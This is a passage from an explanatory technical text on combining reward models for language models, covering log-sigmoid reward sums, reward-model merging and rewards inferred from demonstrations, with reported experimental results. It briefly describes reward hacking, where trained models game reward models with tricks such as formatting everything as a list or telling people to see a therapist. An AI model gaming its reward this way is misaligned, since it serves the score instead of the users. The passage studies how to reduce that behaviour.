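### Tests of the log-sigmoid sum

Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When they used each criterion separately, they set a high reference. For harmlessness it was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness it was a score that only the top 15 percent of the original model's responses reach. When they combined the criteria, they lowered the references to the original model's median, except that during training they set the helpfulness reference at its 75th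 percentile.

A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best of nine weighted raw sums. It also did better when the original model wrote up to 191 responses and the combined reward picked one. That improvement probably comes from favoring responses that meet both criteria, because the original model hasn't been trained to exploit the rewards.

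For a single reward, the transformation made the model less likely to use tricks such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to see a therapist. Subtracting the reference alone had no effect, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse because it depends on C(x).

The results support the method, but the definition of a win closely matches the transformation's definition of "good". The larger reward model also learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

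A later comparison by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, was less favourable. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a single reward and measured how often another model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, after adjusting for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
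| Average of several reward models' parameters | 60.7% |
| Rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid without the logarithm | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that the raw reward caused, but the model was still slightly worse after training than before. Fu, Zhao and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, but the log-sigmoid has no lower bound.

This comparison doesn't test the "and", because it involves only one reward. Adding plain sigmoids would lose the "and", since their sum is the expected number of criteria a response meets. A response that is certain to meet one of two criteria and fail the other gets 1, the same as a response with an even chance on each. The log-sigmoid sum gives the first minus infinity and the second −1.39. A developer who wants stable training and a real "and" may therefore have to give up some of each.

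*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a decoding method that protects the worst-off criterion. The method chooses each block of text in a game where an opponent picks the weights that make the expected reward lowest. Which criterion is worst off depends on C(x), so such a method needs rewards with a common zero, which comparisons alone don't provide.

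### Merging reward models

Another approach is to merge the reward models by averaging their parameters. In the comparison above, the models that Fu, Zhao and colleagues merged all measured the same thing. They were several pieces of evidence about one goal, as with Alice's flights, so averaging can cancel their separate errors but not the errors they share. *UMM-RM* (2025) applies the idea inside a single reward model, which it trains with several specialised parts and then averages into one. According to the paper, this should reduce variance but may increase bias.

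Merging reward models that measure different things is another way of taking a weighted sum of their scores. If two models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their scores exactly. Otherwise the result is an approximation, which can be close. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged models that predict the final reward from a partial response, and found almost the same trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness as from running the models separately and averaging their predictions.

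Someone still has to choose the weights. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges a reward model for text with a model that understands images. It tries weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and uses 400 labelled examples to choose among the merging settings. This works because the merged models can be checked against the labels. Choosing weights for helpfulness and harmlessness this way would require labels from people who judge both at once.

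### Rewards from written examples

Some researchers apply IRL to language models, using human-written responses as the demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such method, which works much like AIRL. Plain imitation is simpler, but the upper bound on its loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

A language model may not need this extra training to provide a reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a line of work that treats the model's raw scores for the next token as a soft Q-function, assuming that the training text is nearly optimal. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation, as for Ana's and Ben's demonstrations, then gives each token the reward log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′), where s is the text so far and s′ is the text with the new token. Adding a token to a text always gives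 the same longer text, so the world here is deterministic and never changes. This removes the ambiguity about chance events that arose with the robot on the wet floor.

Over a whole response, all the V terms except the first cancel, so the total reward is the log-probability of the response plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Comparisons also leave a constant for each prompt undetermined.

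Such a reward mostly reflects what the model already tends to write. Training a model to maximise log-probability without an entropy term makes its text more predictable. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a triviality bias and corrects for it by comparing a model trained on good examples with a more general one.

Adding two of these rewards gives the geometric mixture again. An agent that maximises w₁ log π₁ + w₂ log π₂ plus its own entropy writes each response with probability proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂. The coding model in Shi and colleagues' mixture learned from written examples, so its contribution can be read as a reward inferred from demonstrations. But the developer knows β only for models trained on a reward. If one group of writers produced more varied text, the model trained on it has flatter probabilities, which count for less in the product, as Ben's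 rewards did in the sum.
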